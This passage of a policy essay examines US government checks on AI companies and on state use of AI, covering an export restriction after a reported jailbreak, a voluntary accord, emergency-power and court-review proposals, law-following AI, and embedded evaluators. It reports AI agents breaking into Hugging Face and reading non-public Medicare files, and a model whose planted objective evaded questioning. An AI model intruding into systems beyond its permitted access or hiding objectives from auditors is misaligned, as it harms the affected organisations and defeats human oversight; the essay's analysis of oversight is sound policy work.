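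Anthropic was also less likely to win a legal challenge than it had been against the Pentagon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by agencies. Anthropic had used that law successfully in California. A company can still claim that an export order violates the Constitution, but it would struggle to prove that officials were punishing it for its opinions if they had never published their reasons.

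Anthropic and the government were discussing a solution within days. On 1 September Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026), so the shutdown lasted less than twelve weeks. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

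### The accord and the two task forces

On 29 September the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Anthropic signed it four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation as a security risk.

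The accord has no penalty for companies that break it, but the government can restrict their exports or exclude them from federal contracts. Executives may therefore have felt less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. There's no public evidence that officials threatened anyone to get a signature.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the administration's AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, are vice chairs. The Force has a 120-day mandate, which would end in early February 2027 if it began with the announcement.

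The Force is still only preparing recommendations, so courts have no decision to review yet. Two of its leaders know the subject well, but they have a stake in what it recommends and are unlikely to be neutral about how much freedom officials should have. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that could use AI for surveillance, and Michael wrote the case against Anthropic.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memo of 13 October. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review lists six tasks, including organising criminal and civil enforcement, preventing investigations from interfering with one another, and drafting guidance on prosecuting the unlawful use of AI. The memo emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

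The task force creates no new crimes and gives prosecutors no new powers. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. This could prevent duplicated work, but the National Law Review expects it to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to make their case. The task force also takes over the work of a group that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed, states will be less able to regulate companies that the federal government leaves alone.

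### The administration's case for existing law

The administration doesn't accept that it needs new regulatory powers. On 16 September Michael contrasted Europe's practice of regulating technology in advance with letting companies develop products and enforcing existing laws when something goes wrong. He said he did not know what regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to BOL News. He also thought some people were spreading fear about AI in ways that would benefit established companies.

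Kupor gave more detail on 12 October, saying that developers must test their products before release and tell the government about problems, and that existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility apply to them. MeriTalk reports that he also suggested that independent auditors report to company boards, while officials could still verify the results and take enforcement action. He opposed a general slowdown, because it would not stop other countries from developing AI.

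Michael also said that the government should not nationalize AI companies or buy stakes in them, although it already had a stake in U.S. Steel and had taken 10% of Intel. This policy avoids the conflict of interest that comes with public ownership. He warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power, so he partly agrees with supporters of public ownership about the danger.

There is a good argument for relying on existing laws. They define what is forbidden, so a company can tell in advance what it may do. Courts know how to apply them, and the government has to present evidence, so a company can defend itself if officials accuse it unfairly. But liability comes only after the harm, which may be irreversible. Michael's doubt about the Hugging Face attack also doesn't account for the possibility of inspecting companies beforehand.

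The administration's actions don't fit its argument very well either. Commerce restricted Fable 5 before anyone had shown in court that it had caused harm, which is closer to regulating in advance than to enforcing liability afterwards. The restriction applied to only one company, and there was no published rule that others could read.

The main actions compare as follows.

| Action | Legal authority | Were reasons published? | Who could review it? | What followed? |
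|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic across the government and boycott by contractors, 27 February | Orders by Trump and Hegseth. The procurement law Hegseth cited did not authorise the boycott | Only in social media posts | Federal district court | Suspended in March and ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Procurement law of 2010 | A four-page memo, which Anthropic received only after suing | Federal district court | Suspended in March and ruled unlawful in August |
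| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 3 March | Procurement law of 2018 | Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March | D.C. Circuit | Upheld in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Restriction on access to Fable 5, 12 June | Export control law | No, the letter was private | Courts could hear constitutional claims, but not ordinary claims that it was arbitrary | Anthropic withdrew the model the same day and released an upgraded version by September |
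| White House accord, 29 September | None, since it is voluntary | Announced publicly | Nobody can enforce it in court | Six companies signed |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | The president's authority over the executive branch | Its aims are public | The president. It has made no binding decisions for a court to review | Recommendations are due after 120 days |
| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Internal memo of 13 October | The department has made its aims public | Courts can review the cases that prosecutors bring | It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits |

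### Too much discretion or too little capacity?

People draw opposite lessons from these events. In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the executive can impose serious sanctions on an AI company without clear criteria, published reasons or any way to appeal. It warned that a president could use this power against a company whose models he considers too "woke", and noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may treat ideological bias as a deceptive business practice. It added that the recent agreements don't say which agency judges whether a company has kept its promises, or what counts as breaking them.

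Cato's description fits the Fable 5 letter best. It fits the Pentagon dispute less well, because Hegseth had to cite statutes, two courts reviewed his decision, and the lawsuits forced the government to produce its memo. But the government still announced that punishment before it wrote down its reasons. The accord imposes no sanctions, but its vagueness could give officials more discretion to decide that a company isn't cooperating.

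Other critics say the government does too little. No federal law requires developers to submit a powerful model for testing before they release it, so officials depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Amodei has called for regulation covering every US frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Kupor acknowledged the problem when he said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. But under the accord, the main new outside scrutiny comes from an auditor rather than a government inspector.

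Both criticisms can be right, because officials may have wide freedom to act and still not know enough to act well. In Mann's terms, such a government has despotic power over AI companies but not much infrastructural power.

The clearest example is the Fable 5 episode, in which the government could get the model taken offline within hours, but the warning reportedly came from a rival company's chief executive rather than from the government's own tests. With better technical knowledge, officials might have asked Anthropic to block that particular jailbreak without restricting everyone else. If they couldn't tell how serious the jailbreak was, a broad restriction may have seemed safer.

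Poor information led the government to shut down one company's model because of a reported weakness, but in the Hugging Face case it kept the government from acting. The government played no part in stopping OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and it had no inspectors at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI reports in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI.

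The government has some capacity of its own. It has tested how well models exploit software flaws, and McGuire mentions classified standards for evaluating models. Agencies also began removing Claude within hours of Trump's order. But officials lacked a legal right to test every powerful model before release and a set procedure for acting on the results.

A shortage of expertise can't fully explain the government's actions either, because officials in the dispute with Anthropic seem not to have relied on useful information they had. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each version of Claude before using it, and nothing in the record explained why these tests were not enough to detect the dangers Michael described. Several agencies also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, which suggests that they did not regard the company as a saboteur.

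More inspectors would therefore solve only part of the problem. They could warn the government earlier and help it write narrower orders, but they could not make a hostile official use their findings fairly. Although clear criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would not help officials judge whether a company's next model was safe, they would make it harder for officials to punish the company for its opinions.

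## Checks on a government that holds these powers

Congress could require by law the clear criteria, published reasons and right of appeal that the Fable 5 order lacked. These safeguards would help AI companies that officials treat unfairly. They would do much less for citizens if the government used AI against them, or for a regulator whom the president wanted to dismiss, so those abuses need other checks.

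### A law on when officials may block a model

Dario Amodei proposed a law of this kind on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the last principle would let officials stop companies from training or using a model above a certain capability level unless its safety and security had improved to match.

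According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could stop a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk, but only under a clear procedure. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of wanting rules that his own associates would administer, but it also says the power would be subject to "a defined administrative process." Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. Repeated extensions could hold a company back as effectively as a ban, so they too need published reasons and a right of appeal.

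The main abuse such a law could stop is officials using safety powers to punish a company for its opinions. Numerical thresholds help because officials can't easily bend them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the thresholds Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The proposed rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For scale, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in about two weeks.

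These thresholds determine which companies the law covers. Deciding which of their models are too dangerous is harder, and a bad test could give officials more discretion than no test. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic argued that the government's standard for Fable 5 "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but MeriTalk notes that the UK AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If every model fails a test, the officials who enforce it can choose whom to punish. A better test would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, for example by checking whether it lets testers complete an attack they can't complete with models anyone can download.

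A ban would leave less to officials' judgement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), though someone would still have to decide which systems fit that description.

An agency and the courts that hear appeals would operate this check together. It fails if judges ask only whether the agency's finding was reasonable, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It also fails if companies are afraid to appeal because the same officials will judge their next model. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses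 aligning the officials who could switch it off. An independent court would address part of this objection, but only for companies that can afford to appeal.

The choice of agency also matters. In July 2026, three senators were close to proposing an AI bill when Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions, according to unnamed sources in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Commerce had restricted Fable 5 the month before. Anthropic had said in June that an agency should be able to block models, so it apparently disagreed with the senators about who should hold the power and on what terms.

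### Consent from the legislature

A law about blocking companies' models doesn't limit the government's own use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes requiring Congress's approval for the executive's most dangerous uses of AI. Its paper *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vote on every clerk, because there are too many and each can do only limited harm. But if one AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

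The procedure would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. The law prohibits the use of AI for these purposes, except for testing and for types of system that Congress has approved in advance, such as narrow AI.
3. The executive builds a prototype and sends Congress a report on its design, test results, safeguards and permitted users.
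4. Congress negotiates changes and votes on a bill that permits that particular system. The bill can also specify which later modifications are allowed.
5. Officials who knowingly break the rules, and suppliers who knowingly help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

LawAI's main example is a system that looks for crimes by combining camera footage, purchased data, intelligence and mortgage applications. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody knew about. A malicious government could then investigate its opponents and ignore its friends. Courts would struggle to stop this abuse case by case, because each prosecution might be sound on its own evidence and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out. Before the first prosecution begins, Congress could require regular audits of whom the system flags.

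LawAI concedes that Congress might be too polarised and gridlocked for the job. If Congress fails to vote, the system stays switched off, which protects people from the government but could deprive the police of a useful tool. When the president's party controls Congress, the likely failure is the opposite one, that Congress approves whatever he asks for. Senate confirmation of the president's nominees has the same weakness. When the Senate rejected John Tower as defense secretary in 1989, for example, the president's opponents had the majority.

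The penalties may not deter officials either. LawAI models them on the Antideficiency Act, which bars them from spending money that Congress hasn't provided, but prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction under that law. The Justice Department would have to bring the charges, and it answers to the president. Penalties for suppliers may work better, since a company has to consider what the next administration will do.

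The prohibition would also be hard to enact, because the president it restricts could veto it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. LawAI suggests expiry dates for approvals of especially risky systems, which would avoid the veto problem when Congress wanted to withdraw an approval.

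### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Congress can't anticipate every order that officials will give to an AI system it has approved. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". The refusals are meant to preserve the check that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse illegal orders, and would make an AI-enabled coup harder.

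Scholars at a LawAI workshop in 2025 discussed AI systems that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, an official may lawfully ask an AI agent to find out whether someone has evaded tax, but the agent mustn't break into a bank's computers to do so.

Developers would build this check and inspectors would test it, but someone also has to decide what the law is. The executive's own lawyers are a poor choice. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, relying on a definition of torture that the office abandoned two years later. A system that deferred to those lawyers would have accepted an order to waterboard him. If the system instead relied on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it would have a lot of influence over government policy. The Pentagon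 has made a similar complaint about giving a supplier a veto.

Courts have the best claim to settle the law, but they decide only the disputes that people bring to them, often months later. A workable rule might treat court judgments as binding, even if the president disagrees, and have the system estimate the probability that an order is unlawful when no court has ruled. Let *p* be that probability, *U* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing causes less expected harm when

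*pU* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* > *R* / (*R* + *U*)

Suppose that wrongly arresting members of Congress would be 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing to arrest them. An AI system ordered to make the arrests should then refuse if there is more than a 5% chance that the order is unlawful. For an order to shoot down an incoming missile, a wrongful refusal might be four times as bad as wrongful obedience, so the system should refuse only if the chance that the order is unlawful is above 80%. Congress could set these weights when it approves a deployment, so that neither the developer nor the commander chooses them alone.

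An AI system that follows the law perfectly can still do harm. LawAI, which supports building such systems, warns that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them. An official could also divide an unlawful project into small lawful tasks and give each to a different agent. One agent lists people who attended a protest, another finds their home addresses, and a third checks which of them have unpaid fines. No single task would reveal that the official plans to arrest the protest's organisers. Whoever can retrain the system can also make it stop following the law, so inspectors need to test each new version, including the one officials are using.

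### Equal tools and reliable records

Judges and legislators can't enforce these rules if they don't understand what the executive's systems are doing. LawAI therefore wants a Congressional AI Research Office. Its staff would examine proposed systems and check the tests that the executive and outside evaluators had run. Some would have security clearances and computers for classified work. Each party would have its own staff, the minority party's funding would be protected, and other employees would work for both parties.

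This check targets an executive that conceals what its AI does or gives Congress more material than people can read. Courts and auditors would need similar help. An older or weaker model might miss a flaw that the government's newer model had hidden in a million lines of code. Auditors would need the training records as well as access to a good chatbot, because in a test that Davidson and colleagues describe, the team that could only question a model failed to find its planted objective.

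Investigators also have to control the tools they use. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly entered a computer network that the CIA had supplied to Senate staff investigating its interrogation program. Congress could make a similar mistake by renting its AI through a contract that the executive manages. Even with a separate contract, Congress would probably depend on a company that earns much more from the executive.

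Records matter because an AI system doesn't testify as an official can. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that legal standards for giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume that officials are human. A useful record would therefore show who instructed the system, what it was told about the situation, what it did and which version was running.

Engineers can make such a record very hard to alter secretly. They use a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash. Each entry in the record contains the hash of the previous entry, and the system sends its latest hash to a court every hour. If someone rewrites Tuesday's entry on Friday, the hashes no longer match the ones the court received. The court can keep the hashes without being able to read the secret entries.

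A hash can't show whether an entry was true when the system recorded it, or whether an official gave the real instruction by telephone. It also can't restore a lost record. In 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of prisoners in the agency's custody. Hashes could have shown a court that a file was missing or altered, but not what it contained. A court would therefore need a complete encrypted copy of the records, with a key that the executive couldn't withhold.

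### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

In June 2026 the Supreme Court made another safeguard, independent agencies, much harder to use by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the agencies' members at will. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

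A president can now remove an AI regulator who refuses to block a critic's model, or one who finds that a friend's model is dangerous. An ordinary law can't reverse the ruling, because the Court based it on the Constitution. But Congress still has other ways to keep some decisions out of the president's hands:

- **An office inside Congress.** The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. A similar office could examine models and publish its findings. It couldn't order a company to withdraw one, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an official whom it can remove.
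- **Judges.** Federal judges normally keep their positions for life. The law could require a judge to approve certain orders, as it does for search warrants.
- **State regulators.** The president can't dismiss them. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so that states could go further in most areas. A bipartisan draft bill from June would do the opposite and override state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global.

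Officials at an AI regulator would struggle to claim the protection from removal by the president that Lisa Cook has as a Federal Reserve governor. In a 2025 order, the Supreme Court described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, partly private institution with its own historical tradition, a description that wouldn't fit a new AI agency.

Congress could also discourage dismissals by requiring the president to explain them to Congress and by barring a new regulator from reversing a decision without publishing new evidence. Such rules would probably survive in court if the president could still dismiss whomever he chose. But they are easy to ignore. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled this unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

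### Emergency powers that run out

The law professor Bruce Ackerman designed a check for crises in which the government has to act before anyone can review its decisions. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposes letting the executive use emergency powers on its own authority for a week or two. After that, the powers would end unless the legislature renewed them every two months by growing majorities. If every member of the US Congress voted, the required majorities would be as follows.

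| Period | Share of votes needed | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | 0 | 0 |
| Next two months | More than 50% | 218 | 51 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every further two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, 21 senators could end the emergency after about six months. A president who wanted to extend it would need the support of many of his opponents, which he would be unlikely to get if he were using the powers against them. The proposal would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so they could find out how the government was using its powers.

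Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency every year without a vote, and Congress generally needs two-thirds of both chambers to end it if the president objects. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. South Africa's constitution is closer to Ackerman's plan, because a state of emergency there ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension takes a majority vote, and later ones take 60%.

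Requiring a larger majority for each renewal addresses the ratchet that Higgs described. This works best when the danger passes, but the danger from a downloadable model may persist, and 21 senators could still end the powers that contain it by voting against renewal. Congress would then need to replace the emergency powers with an ordinary law, which it should have time to debate during the first six months. This is reasonable if legislators can agree on a law, but a minority might block renewal to win concessions on something else.

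An expiry date also can't undo what a government has already done with its powers. If AI has built a map of everyone's friends and political contacts, the map will still exist after a vote to renew the powers fails. The law would have to require officials to delete the data and any models trained on it, and let auditors confirm the deletion. Renewal votes don't help much in the first week either, when an AI-assisted coup might already have succeeded. During that week the country would depend more on soldiers, officials and AI systems refusing unlawful orders.

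### An urgent order, hour by hour

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. A government facing an urgent danger couldn't wait for an ordinary court case. ARI proposes an emergency authority for threats that existing safety standards don't cover, with prompt review by a judge. A hypothetical case shows how this could work and how long each check would take.

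Suppose an intelligence agency warns the AI regulator that criminals are using a jailbroken AI model to hack into one hospital every six hours. The warning comes from an informant inside the gang, who might be killed if the gang learned of the warning. The AI company could disable the model's hacking abilities within an hour of receiving an order.

| Time | What happens | What it helps prevent | Delay before the order |
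|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The regulator records the warning and sends a hash of it to a court | Officials changing the evidence later | None |
| First 2 hours | The regulator's engineers test the jailbreak | Action on a false or exaggerated warning | 2 hours |
| Hour 3 | The company's engineers see the jailbreak and suggest the narrowest way to stop it | A needlessly broad shutdown | 1 hour |
| End of hour 3 | The regulator orders the company to disable the model's hacking abilities and writes down the reasons, with a secret section about the informant | An order without reasons | A few minutes |
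| Hour 4 | The company complies | | |
| Hour 27 | A judge hears the regulator, the company and an independent lawyer who has seen the secret section | Weak evidence or a hidden motive | None, because the order is already in force |
| Day 3 | The judge upholds, narrows or cancels the order, and the regulator publishes its reasons without identifying the informant | Secret rules that other companies can't follow | None |
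| Day 14 | The order ends unless the judge extends it after a full hearing | A temporary order becoming permanent | None |
| Day 60 | The court gives its final ruling and decides on compensation | The company bearing the cost of an official mistake | None |

The gang breaks into a hospital every six hours on average. The checks before the order take three hours, and they are worth the delay because they might show that the warning is wrong or that a smaller fix would work. Waiting for the judge's full hearing would take another 24 hours and allow about four more break-ins, so it is better to hold the hearing after the order.

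If the government acts quickly on a warning that turns out to be false, the company bears the losses. Suppose a complete shutdown would cost it $20 million a day. It would lose $60 million if the judge cancelled the order on the third day and $280 million if the order lasted two weeks. Over twelve weeks, roughly the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, it would lose about $1.7 billion. Congress could authorise the government to repay these losses, which would also give officials a reason to choose the narrowest order.

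Other losses are harder to recover. Customers may already have moved to a competitor, and a later ruling in the company's favour wouldn't necessarily bring them back. MeriTalk cites a report that Anthropic's withdrawal of its models led other countries to renew their efforts to rely less on American AI.

The secret evidence also complicates the hearing, because the company can't easily challenge a warning it hasn't seen. Britain has used *special advocates* in some security cases since the late 1990s. These lawyers see the secret material and argue for the person it affects, but once they have seen it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. An advocate might know that the informant was unreliable but not whether the jailbreak was technically serious. In this example, the company's engineers have seen the jailbreak itself, so they can dispute its importance without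 learning who reported it. The government could probably limit much of the secrecy in such cases to the source. After the Fable 5 order, by contrast, House members from both parties were still asking the commerce secretary what risk had justified it, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

The procedure also has to work when the regulator is dishonest. On the day before an election, he might shut down an entire model because opposition campaigns and newspapers were using it, and claim that there was no time for tests. The judge could restore the model on day 3, but people would already have voted. The law could therefore require approval from an on-call judge before a complete shutdown. That judge might decide within an hour, and in the hospital example an hour's delay would allow one-sixth of a break-in on average, compared with four during the wait for a full hearing.

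A judge with an hour to decide would have to rely mostly on the regulator's account and could easily approve a bad order, so the full hearing would still be necessary. The law would also have to prevent the regulator from issuing a new order each time the last one ended, for instance by requiring a judge's approval for any second order based on the same evidence.

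## Checks where companies hold the power

If Congress passes no such law, frontier developers will keep the most capable systems and decide for themselves how to use them. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Outside evaluators, employees, customers, courts and foreign regulators can still put pressure on the company, but some have far more power over it than others.

A case from Australia tests these checks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files at Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 32 to 91 days later depending on the exact dates, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the company did. Until then, officials could not check what the agent had read or close the gap it had used.

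### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with much the same access as an employee, but belongs to another organisation. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's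 approval to publish.

The companies had wanted more control. Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish "without editorial control", but sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

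A separate METR review, which began before this arrangement, shows what an outsider with good access can find. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of improvements in training methods, and staff surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

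METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

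Outsiders could not have found this by testing products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the models behind much of the acceleration were unreleased. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

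METR could not order Anthropic to do anything about these findings. It had also agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and the company removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose that this had happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that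 can protect secrets.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But it was up to Anthropic to decide whether it had, and what to do next. On 30 November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific security incident or concern had led to the decision, so it isn't clear that METR influenced it.

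Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can ask Anthropic for its reasons and publish an opinion of them, but can impose no consequence beyond bad publicity.

### Sacks's objections

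David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rejected the companies' plans on 13 September, the day after Amodei first called for a slowdown. In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they didn't need an antitrust exemption or a regulator to approve their models. He called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and accused the companies of wanting it to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He argued that the companies already had good reasons to be careful, because they could face huge product-liability claims and their customers wanted predictable models.

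Anthropic's delay in November supports Sacks on the first point. The company needed nobody's permission, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which limits how long one company can wait. A company with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but a four-month pause would put its rival in front. If the rival took fewer precautions, the pause might make things worse.

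Companies can also abandon their promises. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms of Anthropic, including that its revised safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that both companies had promised the Biden administration they would publish reports on significant new models, though the promise may not have required them to publish on the day of release.

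Sacks admitted in the same post, "I don't see what you see in the lab." This weakens his argument, because the public can't tell whether a voluntary slowdown is long enough unless someone outside the company can look inside the lab.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donations fund it, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also criticised Anthropic openly, saying in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). This makes it unlikely that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic does, but it doesn't rule out the personal ties that Sacks alleged when he questioned METR's independence.

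METR's need for access is a bigger problem than its funding. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and if an evaluator embarrasses one company, others may stop inviting it. The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, acknowledged that this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

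A regulator could solve this by assigning evaluators to companies and guaranteeing their access. The White House accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. If Sacks is right that an evaluator chosen by the company can't be independent, that is an argument for having a public body choose, which would require more government involvement than he wants.

### Liability and competition

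Sacks would rely on lawsuits and customers. In a liability case, the victim has to show that the company's carelessness or defective product caused a loss, and the company then pays for the loss. No official needs to understand the model beforehand, and the company can choose the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it. Its expected payment is

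*p* × *d* × *w* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *d* the chance that the victim traces it to the company, *w* the chance that the victim then wins in court, *H* the size of the harm and *A* the most that the company can pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and removes a 10% chance of an intrusion that would do $50 million of damage. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $5 million. But if victims trace 40% of intrusions and win half of those cases, the company expects to save only $1 million and has no financial reason to buy it. Courts could restore the incentive by making the company pay five times the damage whenever it loses. This would fail for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

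Medicare would also have trouble proving a large loss if an agent had read files without changing them. Liability might even discourage companies from reporting intrusions, since a report gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit.

Competition is best at correcting faults that customers notice. A customer can switch to another developer if an agent deletes their files, but may never find out if the agent breaks into someone else's system while doing its job well. Competitors sometimes expose each other's weaknesses, as when Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the government about Fable 5. But competition also rewards the company that releases first, which leaves less time for testing.

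### Audits and incident reports

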